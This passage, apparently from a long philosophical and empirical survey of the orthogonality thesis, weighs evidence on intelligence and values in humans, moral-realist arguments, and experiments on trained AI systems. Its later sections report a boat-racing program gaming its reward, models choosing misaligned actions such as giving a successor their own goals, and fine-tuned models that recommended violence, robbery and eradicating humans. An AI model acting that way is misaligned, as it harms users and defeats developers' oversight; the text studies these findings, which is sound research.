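According to Dolan, low intelligence is associated mainly with reactive violence (impulsive outbursts in response to frustration or a threat) and less with planned violence. This weakens the case that intelligent people have better values, because reactive violence is weaker evidence of a person's goals than planned violence. A driver who punches a stranger and then regrets it may want the same things as a driver who keeps his temper, but be worse at acting on what he wants.

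Intelligent people also have selfish reasons to obey the law. A woman who can earn a good salary as an accountant has little reason to rob a shop, even if she is greedy. In *Smarter People Are Less Violent*, Stewart-Williams lists some explanations that Jacob and colleagues offer. Smarter people tend to do better at school and work, which makes their lives more stable, and they are better at foreseeing the consequences of aggression. They also tend to have more self-control and more empathy. Of these explanations, only empathy involves caring about other people.

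The commenter who answered Aaronson would expect intelligence to improve conduct only in people who already have some moral aims. Frisell's team mention clinical studies suggesting that among people with psychopathic personalities, higher intelligence may go with more violence. If so, intelligence would be helping those people do what they wanted. The evidence is too thin to settle this, but it fits the commenter's reply better than the view that intelligence itself gives people good goals.

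### Generosity and cooperation

People can be harmless without being kind, so studies of giving and cooperation are also relevant. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* summarises several of them. In one, people with greater verbal ability were more likely to give to charity and gave more, even after the researchers controlled for income, wealth, education, health and personality. Controlling for income is important because intelligent people tend to earn more, and Vanags, Cutler and colleagues (2025) found in *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences* that richer people behaved more generously across 76 countries.

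The same summary mentions an analysis of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more for every 100 points higher their college's average score was on the SAT admissions test.

Suppose that each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, he gets $5 and the other gets nothing. After each round there is a probability $\delta$ that the game continues. If your partner will cooperate until you refuse and never again afterwards, your expected winnings are

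$$\text{always cooperate: }\frac{3}{1-\delta}\qquad\text{always refuse: }5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

With a 75% chance of another round, cooperating earns $12 on average and refusing earns $8. With a 25% chance, cooperating earns $4 and refusing earns about $5.33. A completely selfish player who understood the game would therefore cooperate only when another round was likely.

Higher intelligence seems to go with more cooperation mainly when people expect to keep interacting. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* describes an experiment by Proto and colleagues in which more intelligent groups cooperated no more than others at the start of a long game but learned to do so over time. When the game was likely to end sooner, intelligence made no significant difference. Yamagishi and colleagues found that people who made the most selfish choices had higher IQs, though these people may behave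 selfishly only when they expect no later consequences. Another team's results fit this pattern less well. In a game that lasted exactly ten rounds, a person's own ability didn't predict cooperation, but pairs with a higher average ability cooperated more.

People may cooperate in these games out of kindness or foresight, and the results don't show which. A paperclip maximiser would also cooperate in the long game if the prizes were paperclips. The charity studies are better evidence of concern for others because donors usually get little back, although some enjoy being admired.

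The results are different when people are asked directly about their values. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* describes a study based on a theory that moral judgements rest on six foundations, which are intuitions about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. People with higher cognitive ability endorsed these foundations less strongly. It is hard to say whether this makes their values worse, because someone who attaches little importance to authority may be callous, or may have thought about what authorities have done.

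A minor example comes from the LessWrong discussion *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* (2025). One participant used PersonalityMap, a website with an AI model that predicts correlations between answers to survey questions, to check how scores on the ACT, an American admissions test, related to statements loosely connected with doing good. He found no meaningful positive correlation. These were predictions, probably based mostly on data from Americans. The discussion also raises the problem that people's descriptions of their own morality may not match their behaviour.

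### From people to other minds

Even a strong correlation between intelligence and good values among humans would be weak evidence about all possible minds. Suppose a car maker fits better brakes to its more powerful models. Power and braking go together in its cars only because of the company's choices, and a mechanic could still put a huge engine in a car with terrible brakes. Humans similarly share a basic brain design, most inherit some capacity for sympathy, and most grow up among adults who praise kindness and punish theft. The Swedish study shows what happens when intelligence varies and nearly all of this stays in place, but an artificial mind might have none of it.

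The range of human ability is also narrow. Aaronson imagines Yudkowsky objecting that the gap between the mathematician Évariste Galois and the average school bully is microscopic compared with the gap between a superintelligence and Galois. It would be reckless to extend either the crime figures or the psychopathy figures across the larger gap. For the same reason, defenders of the thesis can't use the weakness of the correlation to show that superintelligences would be indifferent to us.

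Evidence about whether more intelligent people have better values is more relevant to AIs modeled on humans. Armstrong expects people to make human-level AIs as much like humans as they can, because the human mind is the only real model of general intelligence they have. That evidence would apply almost directly to a digital copy of a particular person, at least until someone altered the copy. It applies less directly to systems that learn from human writing. One of the commenters who thought Aaronson had misunderstood the thesis still agreed that intelligence and goals aren't strictly orthogonal in GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, because human text had shaped it so heavily.

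For minds like these, the human evidence gives some reason to expect ability and decent behaviour to go together slightly more often than chance, but it doesn't justify skipping checks. In the Swedish figures, about one in 40 men with an IQ of 115 had a conviction for violence, even though they all had human brains and most had human families to teach them not to be violent.

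## If there are moral truths, must a superintelligence act on them?

Among humans, intelligence and decent behaviour go together only weakly, but some critics of the orthogonality thesis think a sufficiently intelligent mind would have to behave decently. Their argument starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is a fact that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, a superintelligence should be able to discover it, much as it would discover facts about physics. Whether the discovery would change what the machine does depends on whether knowing that an act is wrong would make it want to avoid that act.

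### Hume on belief and desire

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that knowledge alone never moves anyone to act. A woman who believes her house is on fire will run outside only if she also wants to live. In his *Dissertation on the Passions*, Hume writes that reason, in the strict sense of judging what is true and false, can never by itself be "any motive to the will".

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume allows that a feeling or desire can be unreasonable in two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as a fear of ghosts does, or the person acting on it may choose means that won't work. Otherwise reason can neither justify nor condemn it. He concludes that it wouldn't be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. A paperclip maximiser that correctly predicts that its plan will produce paperclips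 and kill people makes neither mistake.

Philosophers call the claim that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire the "Humean theory of motivation". Whether Hume held it in its modern form is disputed, and *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* argues that he doesn't belong in the modern debate. Bostrom points out that the theory would support the orthogonality thesis by removing an objection to it, which the philosopher John Danaher calls the motivating belief objection in his blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). The objection is that some true beliefs motivate anyone who has them, and that more intelligent agents have more true beliefs, so a sufficiently intelligent agent must have certain goals. If the Humean theory is right, a machine could believe every moral truth and still need a desire from another source to act on them.

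That would answer the objection, but it wouldn't prove the thesis. Even if beliefs never produce desires, intelligence might lead to good desires in another way, such as through the entangled learning that Railton describes.

### If Hume was wrong

Many philosophers reject the Humean theory. According to Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, some think that beliefs can sometimes motivate on their own, and others that moral judgements are a third kind of mental state, with features of both beliefs and desires. Bostrom therefore avoids relying on Hume, and describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate.

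One is that the machine might have another desire strong enough to override them. Suppose the island planner comes to believe that killing is wrong, and that this belief alone makes it count each death as a loss of $m$ paperclips. If a plan yields $c$ paperclips and causes $d$ deaths, its score is

$$u=c-m\,d$$

| Plan | Deaths | Score if $m$ = 1,000 | Score if $m$ = 3,000 | Score if $m$ = 5,000 |
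|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory as usual | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Melt down the cars and boats as well | 100 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Strip the whole island | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −3,000,000 |

When $m$ is 1,000, the planner believes that killing is wrong and has some motivation to avoid it, but still strips the island. It leaves everyone alive only when $m$ is above 4,900.

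Danaher expects a staunch moral realist to reply that true moral beliefs would probably override anything else the agent wanted. This is a much stronger claim than that moral beliefs provide some motivation. People often do things they believe to be wrong because they are tired, frightened or short of money. The realist would have to explain why moral beliefs so often fail to override other motives in people but would always do so in a machine.

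Bostrom next suggests that a machine could be extremely intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Danaher compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours whatever helps a creature survive, which might sometimes include false beliefs. A machine might likewise achieve its goals without having true beliefs about everything. Danaher notes that Plantinga's argument is hotly contested, and that people building an AI would presumably want it to believe the truth. He still thinks Bostrom's claim is hard to defeat, because Bostrom claims only that high intelligence doesn't guarantee true beliefs in every domain.

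This seems the best of the three suggestions, because moral beliefs may be unusually easy for a planner to do without. The island planner will make fewer paperclips if it is mistaken about the melting point of steel, but just as many if it is mistaken about whether killing is wrong. It does need to know that the islanders disapprove of killing, so that it can predict when they will fight back, but it can know this without knowing whether they are right.

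Finally, Bostrom suggests that people might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. Danaher finds this hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as working like a belief. Any system that reliably gets results must have information about the world, and many people would call that information its beliefs. The suggestion is more plausible if it means only that the system's information lacks whatever makes some human beliefs motivating. For example, a satnav stores the locations of hospitals, but this information doesn't motivate it to go to them.

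Danaher has some sympathy with the motivating belief objection. But he thinks the philosophy is so uncertain, and the danger so great, that people should for now act as if the orthogonality thesis were true. That is sensible advice about risk, though it gives no further reason to believe the thesis.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Bostrom's main example of someone who may be irrational without being unintelligent is Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who would rather be in agony next Tuesday than in mild pain on any other day. Parfit rules out ordinary mistakes. The man knows that the pain on Tuesday will be worse, that he will be the one to feel it, and that Tuesday is only a conventional label. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone does. By Hume's standard there is nothing to criticise, and Parfit thought this showed that the standard was too weak, since choosing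 the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, a critic of the orthogonality thesis, answers that a clever enough agent would see the indifference as a mistake, because it would realise that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is. In the same way, the blogger argues, a mind millions of times cleverer than von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. The blogger adds that a superintelligence would have to know a great deal of mathematics, which nobody can see or touch, and that an ability to discover mathematical truths should extend to moral ones.

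But Parfit's man already knows that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is. More facts about pain or calendars won't change his preference, because he isn't mistaken about either. The only thing he has left to learn is that his preference is irrational, and he might accept that and still book the operation for Tuesday.

The comparison with mathematics is also doubtful, because a strange preference, unlike the belief that 2 + 2 = 5, can be consistent and cause no accidents. One reader of the blogger's essay compared the space of possible beliefs to a huge spider's web with many dense, coherent clusters. On this view, reasoning moves a thinker towards a nearby cluster, but nothing marks out the true one, so someone who starts in the wrong place may never reach it. The blogger replied that reasoning does more than make beliefs coherent, and that people can discover deep new truths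 by it. He may be right, but the example of the hedonist doesn't show this, or that learning such truths would change what the hedonist wanted.

Bostrom's use of the example also has a weakness. Suppose the man has a mild operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he pays $10 to exchange it for an agonising one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, when he cares about that day's pain again, he pays $1,000 to change it back. He has spent $1,010 to end up where he started, and he might do the same next week. Someone with the "impeccable instrumental rationality" that Bostrom attributes to him would have to foresee this and prevent it, perhaps by choosing a hospital that refused to change bookings.

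So the man can be highly intelligent, but only if he plans around his own future objections. He may seem foolish partly because of this conflict with himself, which many strange goals don't involve. It wouldn't arise for a man who didn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he was feeling it, or for a paperclip maximiser, whose goal stays the same from day to day.

Bostrom is therefore right that someone could have this indifference and still be very good at predicting and planning. Bentham's Bulldog could also be right that a fully rational agent wouldn't have it, but to apply this to a superintelligence, the blogger needs to show that an agent very good at predicting and planning would also be fully rational.

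### From moral truths to a moral machine

The strongest argument against the thesis states openly what such critics have to assume. It appears in Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, and has three premises:

1. Moral realism is true, so there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what those truths are.
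3. Moral internalism is true, so anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it.

If all three are true, it seems that a superintelligence would know what is right and be moved to do it. In his 2021 paper, Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that it would defeat most of his own case that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal, and he thinks that Müller and Cannon rely on moral realism without saying so. The internalism in this combination is stronger than the usual kind, because under it any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth must act on it. The argument needs this stronger kind because, with ordinary internalism, the superintelligence could be like the planner that counts each death as a loss of 1,000 paperclips.

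Häggström doubts that the whole combination is true, but he argues that people should give it a probability above zero and below one. This lowers the estimated risk from a badly designed AI without eliminating it.

Philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality are divided over the premises. Dung reports their answers to the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. About 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% anti-realism. For moral internalism the figure was 41%, while 45% favoured externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and have no motivation to do it. The survey had no question about whether moral truths can be known, but Dung says that scepticism about this plays only a minor role in current debates.

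These figures don't show how many people accept both realism and internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the share could be anywhere from 7% to 41%. It would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated, but Dung says realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which suggests the real figure is lower.

Hume's theory helps to explain why realists often give up internalism. A realist normally thinks that a moral judgement is a belief about a moral fact. If Hume's theory is right and beliefs can't motivate by themselves, moral judgements can't either, and people will act on them only if they have a suitable desire. Finlay attributes this view to externalists. A realist who wants to keep internalism has to reject Hume's theory. So does anyone who uses Häggström's argument and takes moral judgements to be ordinary beliefs.

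A milder version of the argument avoids the word "must". *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* says that more intelligent agents tend to have truer beliefs, including truer moral beliefs, and that believing something to be wrong is a strong motive for not doing it. It concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. A commenter objects that several tendencies in the right direction don't add up to "likely". Suppose that intelligence has a correlation of .5 with true beliefs in general, that true beliefs have the same correlation with true moral beliefs, and that true moral beliefs have it with good goals. If nothing else connects them, the correlation between intelligence and good goals is

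$$0.5\times0.5\times0.5=0.125$$

In Aaronson's terms, that is an angle of about 83 degrees. Another commenter points out that believing there is an objectively privileged system in which killing is wrong is very different from believing that killing is wrong, and even more different from deciding not to kill.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AIs will come to agree about values. On this view, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the true values whether or not its designers wanted it to. But the paper also points out that people can break moral laws, unlike physical laws, and that nobody could deserve praise or blame if they couldn't. If a genuine moral agent can know a moral law and still break it, then a machine could discover moral truths and not act on them.

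Even a machine that always acted on the moral truth might not be good for people. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book about what might happen if morality required creating as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence might then convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. It would convert human brains too, because they are far from that arrangement. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would reserve the Milky Way for us and use the rest of the accessible universe for pleasure, but a machine that had to follow the moral truth might not be free to accept it.

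### The amoralist

Dung accepts all three of Häggström's premises for the sake of argument but denies that they make a dangerous superintelligence impossible. He starts with the amoralist, who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* puts it, seems to make moral judgements "while remaining utterly indifferent". An example would be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers on the duty to help the poor and gives students wise advice about their own duties, but has never felt any urge to help anyone.

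Externalists cite psychopaths and people with depression as evidence against internalism, arguing that someone can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated to do it (Bromwich 2013). The clinical evidence on psychopaths is less clear than this suggests. If the externalists are right, Häggström's third premise is false and his argument fails.

Internalists can't accept that description of the professor, but they rarely deny that someone could behave as he does. According to Dung, they say that he isn't making real moral judgements. When he says that people ought to help the poor, he may mean only that others call this a duty, or he may not fully have the concept of a duty. Under either explanation, he still writes equally good papers and does nothing to help the poor.

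Dung applies the same point to machines. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitating. Internalism doesn't rule this out. It implies only that the machine's statement wasn't a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting."

His reply works because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how intelligent agents will behave. Similarly, we might say that a promise is sincere only if the speaker intends to keep it. This definition makes swindlers' promises insincere, but it doesn't make swindlers any more likely to keep them.

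It also exposes a problem in Häggström's second premise, that an intelligent agent can learn the moral truths. If learning them means being able to work out and explain what is right, a superintelligence could surely do it, but so can the professor, and it doesn't motivate him. If learning them means making sincere judgements in the internalist's sense, an agent has to be motivated before it counts as having learned them, and we need another reason to think that intelligence would supply the motivation. The argument seems to work only if "learn" has the first meaning in one premise and the second in the next.

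An internalist might object that the professor is missing something. Perhaps nobody can fully understand that cruelty is wrong without being repelled by it, just as nobody can fully understand what red looks like without seeing it. A machine that wasn't repelled would then lack some knowledge that ordinary people have, so it might not be superintelligent. Bostrom anticipated a version of this objection. He allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, but suggests that a machine could lack the faculty for comprehending them and still be superb at reaching its goals, much as a colour-blind general can still win a war. To answer this, the internalist would have to show that an agent without moral understanding would also be bad at planning, and internalism alone doesn't establish this.

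Many internalists hold a weaker view called conditional internalism. It says that someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something will be motivated to do it if she meets a condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A woman with severe depression might judge that she ought to visit her sick brother but feel no motivation to go. Conditional internalism allows that her judgement is sincere, because she doesn't meet the condition. On many versions, other motives can also override the moral one, as when someone means to visit her brother but watches football instead.

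Dung points out that a superintelligence might not meet the condition either. It is not a psychologically normal human being, and whether it is practically rational depends on what practical rationality involves. If this is skill in reaching one's goals, a superintelligence has it, but then it is hard to see why a rational paperclip maximiser would be moved by a duty to protect people. If it includes responding properly to moral reasons, a machine meets the condition only if it already has the good motives that the argument was supposed to establish.

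*Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022) suggests that moral realism may be true in a modest sense. A community's moral norms would be the rules behind its members' praise and blame, with obvious mistakes and inconsistencies corrected. On this view, a superintelligence could discover every moral truth by studying people. But it could do so without adopting the norms, just as an anthropologist can learn all the rules of a tribe without adopting them. Bostrom distinguishes predicting these norms from valuing them for their own sake, and suggests that psychopaths may be able to predict them but not value them in this way.

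Lu (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Meta-ethics and AI*. On Lu's account, an AI has an ethics of its own only if it works out moral principles for itself, intends to act on them, and can revise them on reflection. Lu treats these as separate capacities, so a machine could be brilliant at working out moral principles without intending to follow any of them. By Lu's criteria, such a machine would have no ethics of its own, but it could still have a goal.

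### Gewirth's argument

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality without starting from moral facts or moral feelings. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts herself unless she respects the freedom and well-being of every other purposeful agent. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes this principle as an amended version of the golden rule. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) proposed using it to protect humanity from superintelligent machines.

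In outline, Gewirth's agent reasons like this:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least by my own standards.
3. I can't act for any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them.
6. I claim this right because I am an agent, so every other agent must have it too.

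The argument appeals to Kornai because it doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, so no machine can do it, whatever its utility function and however intelligent it is. Kornai hopes that a proof of Gewirth's principle would bind machines just as firmly. He accepts that people can choose almost any final goal, but says that the argument, if it is free of errors, would "trump the Orthogonality Thesis" for machines able to follow it. His aim is to stop machines from destroying us, not to give them a complete morality.

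Kornai asked for a version of the argument that a computer could check. *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) reports that David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller have produced one. Their paper *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) describes such an encoding, which concludes that any intelligent agent is committed to asserting that all agents have these rights. The computer check establishes that this conclusion follows from the encoded premises and definitions, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

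The most doubtful step is the one from needing something to claiming a right to it. A chess player needs her king to go on playing, but she doesn't think her opponent wrongs her by attacking it. A paperclip maximiser could likewise regard its freedom as necessary and defend it by every available means without thinking that anyone had a duty to leave it alone. It would then have claimed no right that consistency required it to grant to others. Gewirth argued at length that agents who deny that there are any rights contradict themselves, and so do agents who claim rights only for themselves. But it is hard to find the contradiction in a machine that accepts that others have needs too and still takes what they need.

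Kornai quotes several critics of Gewirth's central claim. Kai Nielsen thought that it "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find out where. E. J. Bond complained that it turns wickedness into a kind of intellectual incompetence. Kornai accepts that description and says it is the whole point, because more competent machines would then restrain less competent ones from doing wrong. Robert Nozick's objection is more damaging. Someone whom a philosopher has shown to be irrational can "skip away happily" with his old beliefs if he doesn't mind the label.

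A machine can violate a proven moral principle, whereas it cannot square the circle, whatever it thinks of the proof. If it killed everyone in defiance of Gewirth's principle, the only consequence for the machine would be an inconsistency in its commitments. Kornai himself calls the pain of such a contradiction "relatively mild" and says that people live with contradictions all the time. He hopes that machines that accept the principle will reason better and so outcompete the rest, but he describes this part of the proposal as speculative.

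He also worries that a machine might accept the principle but not apply it to humans. People have often denied the rights of their enemies by declaring them subhuman, and most of us see nothing wrong with using an earthworm as bait. A superintelligence might similarly think that humans have too little foresight to count as agents. In the slides *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) still holds that an AI that declares it can set its own goals thereby submits to Gewirth's principle. That would settle whether the machine counts as an agent, but not whether humans do.

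Kornai and colleagues return to Hume, who wrote that reason is and ought to be the slave of the passions. They imagine a machine with one part that proves theorems and another that pursues whatever it has learned to value, and they ask which should control the other. In people, the passions often prevail. Someone can decide to stop breathing, but the lower part of her brain soon overrules her. Yet people also stay in danger for the sake of a principle, and Kornai and colleagues think that ethical behaviour may require a machine whose reasoning can likewise overrule its drives. They don't claim to know how to build one, and propose testing different designs in a closed environment where the machines can only prove theorems. Whichever design they choose, other people could build a machine whose drives control its reasoning. Its theorem prover could have checked every line of Gewirth's argument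 while its utility function still counted only paperclips.

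## Are capability and values independent in AI systems trained today?

Kornai's machine, with a theorem prover in one part and a utility function in another, is imaginary, but researchers can now train real AI systems and measure what they can do and what they tend to choose. A capable system with bad values would be an example of the combination that is possible according to the orthogonality thesis, at least at that system's level of ability. Researchers can also compare many systems to see whether ability and values tend to go together, which the thesis leaves open.

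### Training for almost any reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. The programmers choose what to reward. Dung argues that this method already separates goals from ability, because a system can become excellent at earning almost any reward. The same method could train one program to win at chess and another to lose as quickly as possible.

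Programs also become very good at earning rewards that their designers chose badly. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to score highly by driving in circles and hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and getting better at scoring never led it to finish the race.

Dung notes that the method works only if rewards aren't too rare. A robot that began by moving at random and earned a reward only for finished paperclips might never make one, and so never learn anything. He also uses "goal" in a thin sense, in which stating a system's goal means describing a pattern in its behaviour. The boat program had the goal of scoring points in this sense, but someone who thinks goals require more could deny that it had any.

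These cases show that a program can be skilled at a narrow task while pursuing an odd goal, but not that the same skills can serve different goals. Each program learned its skills for a single reward, and the boat program may have been a terrible racer. According to Dung, undermining the thesis requires showing that a system can learn certain abilities only if it has particular goals. He leaves open whether many different rewards could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only a few could, broad ability would indirectly limit a system's goals.

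### Abilities and values from the same text

Developers have mostly produced broad ability by starting with a language model rather than by rewarding an untrained program. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to give answers that people approve of. Most of its knowledge comes from the text, and Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that many of its values do too. In his example, a model that has learned how people write will probably complete "Killing innocent people is" with "evil" or "morally wrong", because the sentences it learned English from also expressed moral judgements. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

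But human writing also includes propaganda, murderers' confessions and the dialogue of Hannibal Lecter. A model that could continue only the speeches of decent people would be bad at predicting novels. A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive*, a LessWrong essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, suggests that language models therefore have a limited kind of orthogonality, in which they can pursue any goal that a human might plausibly have. That range doesn't obviously include a goal like maximizing the number of paperclips and nothing else.

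Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how far a model's values depend on its training text. They trained models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the material about AI. For one model they removed most of it. For two others they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, showing AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other. They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against what people wanted from the AI.

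| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Each question had two options, so guessing would give about 50%, and the 45% may partly reflect guessing by a fairly small model. The added documents dealt with situations like those in the main questions, which makes the 9% less impressive, but the rate fell just as sharply on the separate questions, which the documents didn't cover. The changes lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. Some of the effect remained after the later training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34%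 of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

Heylighen is therefore right that abilities and values come from the same source, but they can still vary independently. A child might learn both French and table manners from her grandmother, but she could have learned French just as well from someone with worse manners. However, the experiment measured which actions the models picked in a quiz, and they might act differently in practice.

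### Emergent misalignment

Much less training can change how a finished model behaves. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they briefly trained it further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 programming requests with answers that had security flaws (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). None of them was about violence or the future of humanity. Yet the fine-tuned model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money, gave users dangerous advice and argued for eradicating humans. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task leads to bad conduct on unrelated subjects.

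Wang and colleagues got the same result with bad advice. They produced 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each question. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

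Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on another OpenAI model when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A grader's score carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang's team suspect that a generally malicious character is easy to reach through training, perhaps because the model already contains one. In their written reasoning, some of these models referred to such a character, including a "bad boy" persona.

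The team also looked for the character inside GPT-4o, using a tool that separates the network's activity into about 2.1 million features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. A neural network has no separate component for its goal, but this feature comes close to being a control for one part of a model's values.

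A model that recommends a bank robbery might just have become stupid. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured ability separately to find out. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 sets of examples and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training. If a model showed some behaviour at a rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, they scored the change as

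$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

If deception rose from 20% of answers to 60%, for example, the score would be 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model's behavior became as bad as it could. The table gives averages over all the training sets. Changes in ability and in the share of coherent answers are in percentage points.

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability | Change in coherent answers |
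|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Four of the models behaved clearly worse after training, while their scores on tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions moved by less than two points. This is good evidence that values can change while ability stays roughly the same. Models trained on the same questions with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the change. However, the last column shows that those four models also gave more muddled answers, which the team left out when scoring behaviour. Ministral lost enough ability that some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.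 The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B doesn't show that its values are especially firm, because it may reflect the fine-tuning method, which left much of that model's unusual network untouched.

Later work has reproduced the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27% of the time after fine-tuning on medicine or sport, and 35% after finance. It is less certain how easily the misalignment can be reversed. Wang's team removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. But in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues found that rapid recoveries in their own experiments largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers. They also reproduced emergent misalignment, but think it depends heavily on superficial features of the training examples.

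Narrow training can also make a model behave better. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on examples of good conduct. It became safer even on categories of request that the examples left out. But the outcome of narrow training also depends on the model's state beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterward.

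In these models, different values are tied to each other more closely than to ability. A developer who tries to change only how a model writes code may also change its output about humanity. The weaker tie to ability counts against a simple version of Railton's entanglement hypothesis, on which a loss of moral responsiveness should seriously damage other abilities. But the models acquired their abilities from ordinary human text before fine-tuning began. Railton could still be right that a system would learn less well if it lacked moral responsiveness from the start. Even the models that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch don't rule this out, because they too learned from a great deal of normal human writing.

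### Do more capable models want similar things?

Training can pull ability and values apart, but they might still be correlated in the models that developers actually build. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model to choose between pairs of them. They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Because a model's answers can vary, they gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, so that the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

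$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the same function as in the Swedish crime figures. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

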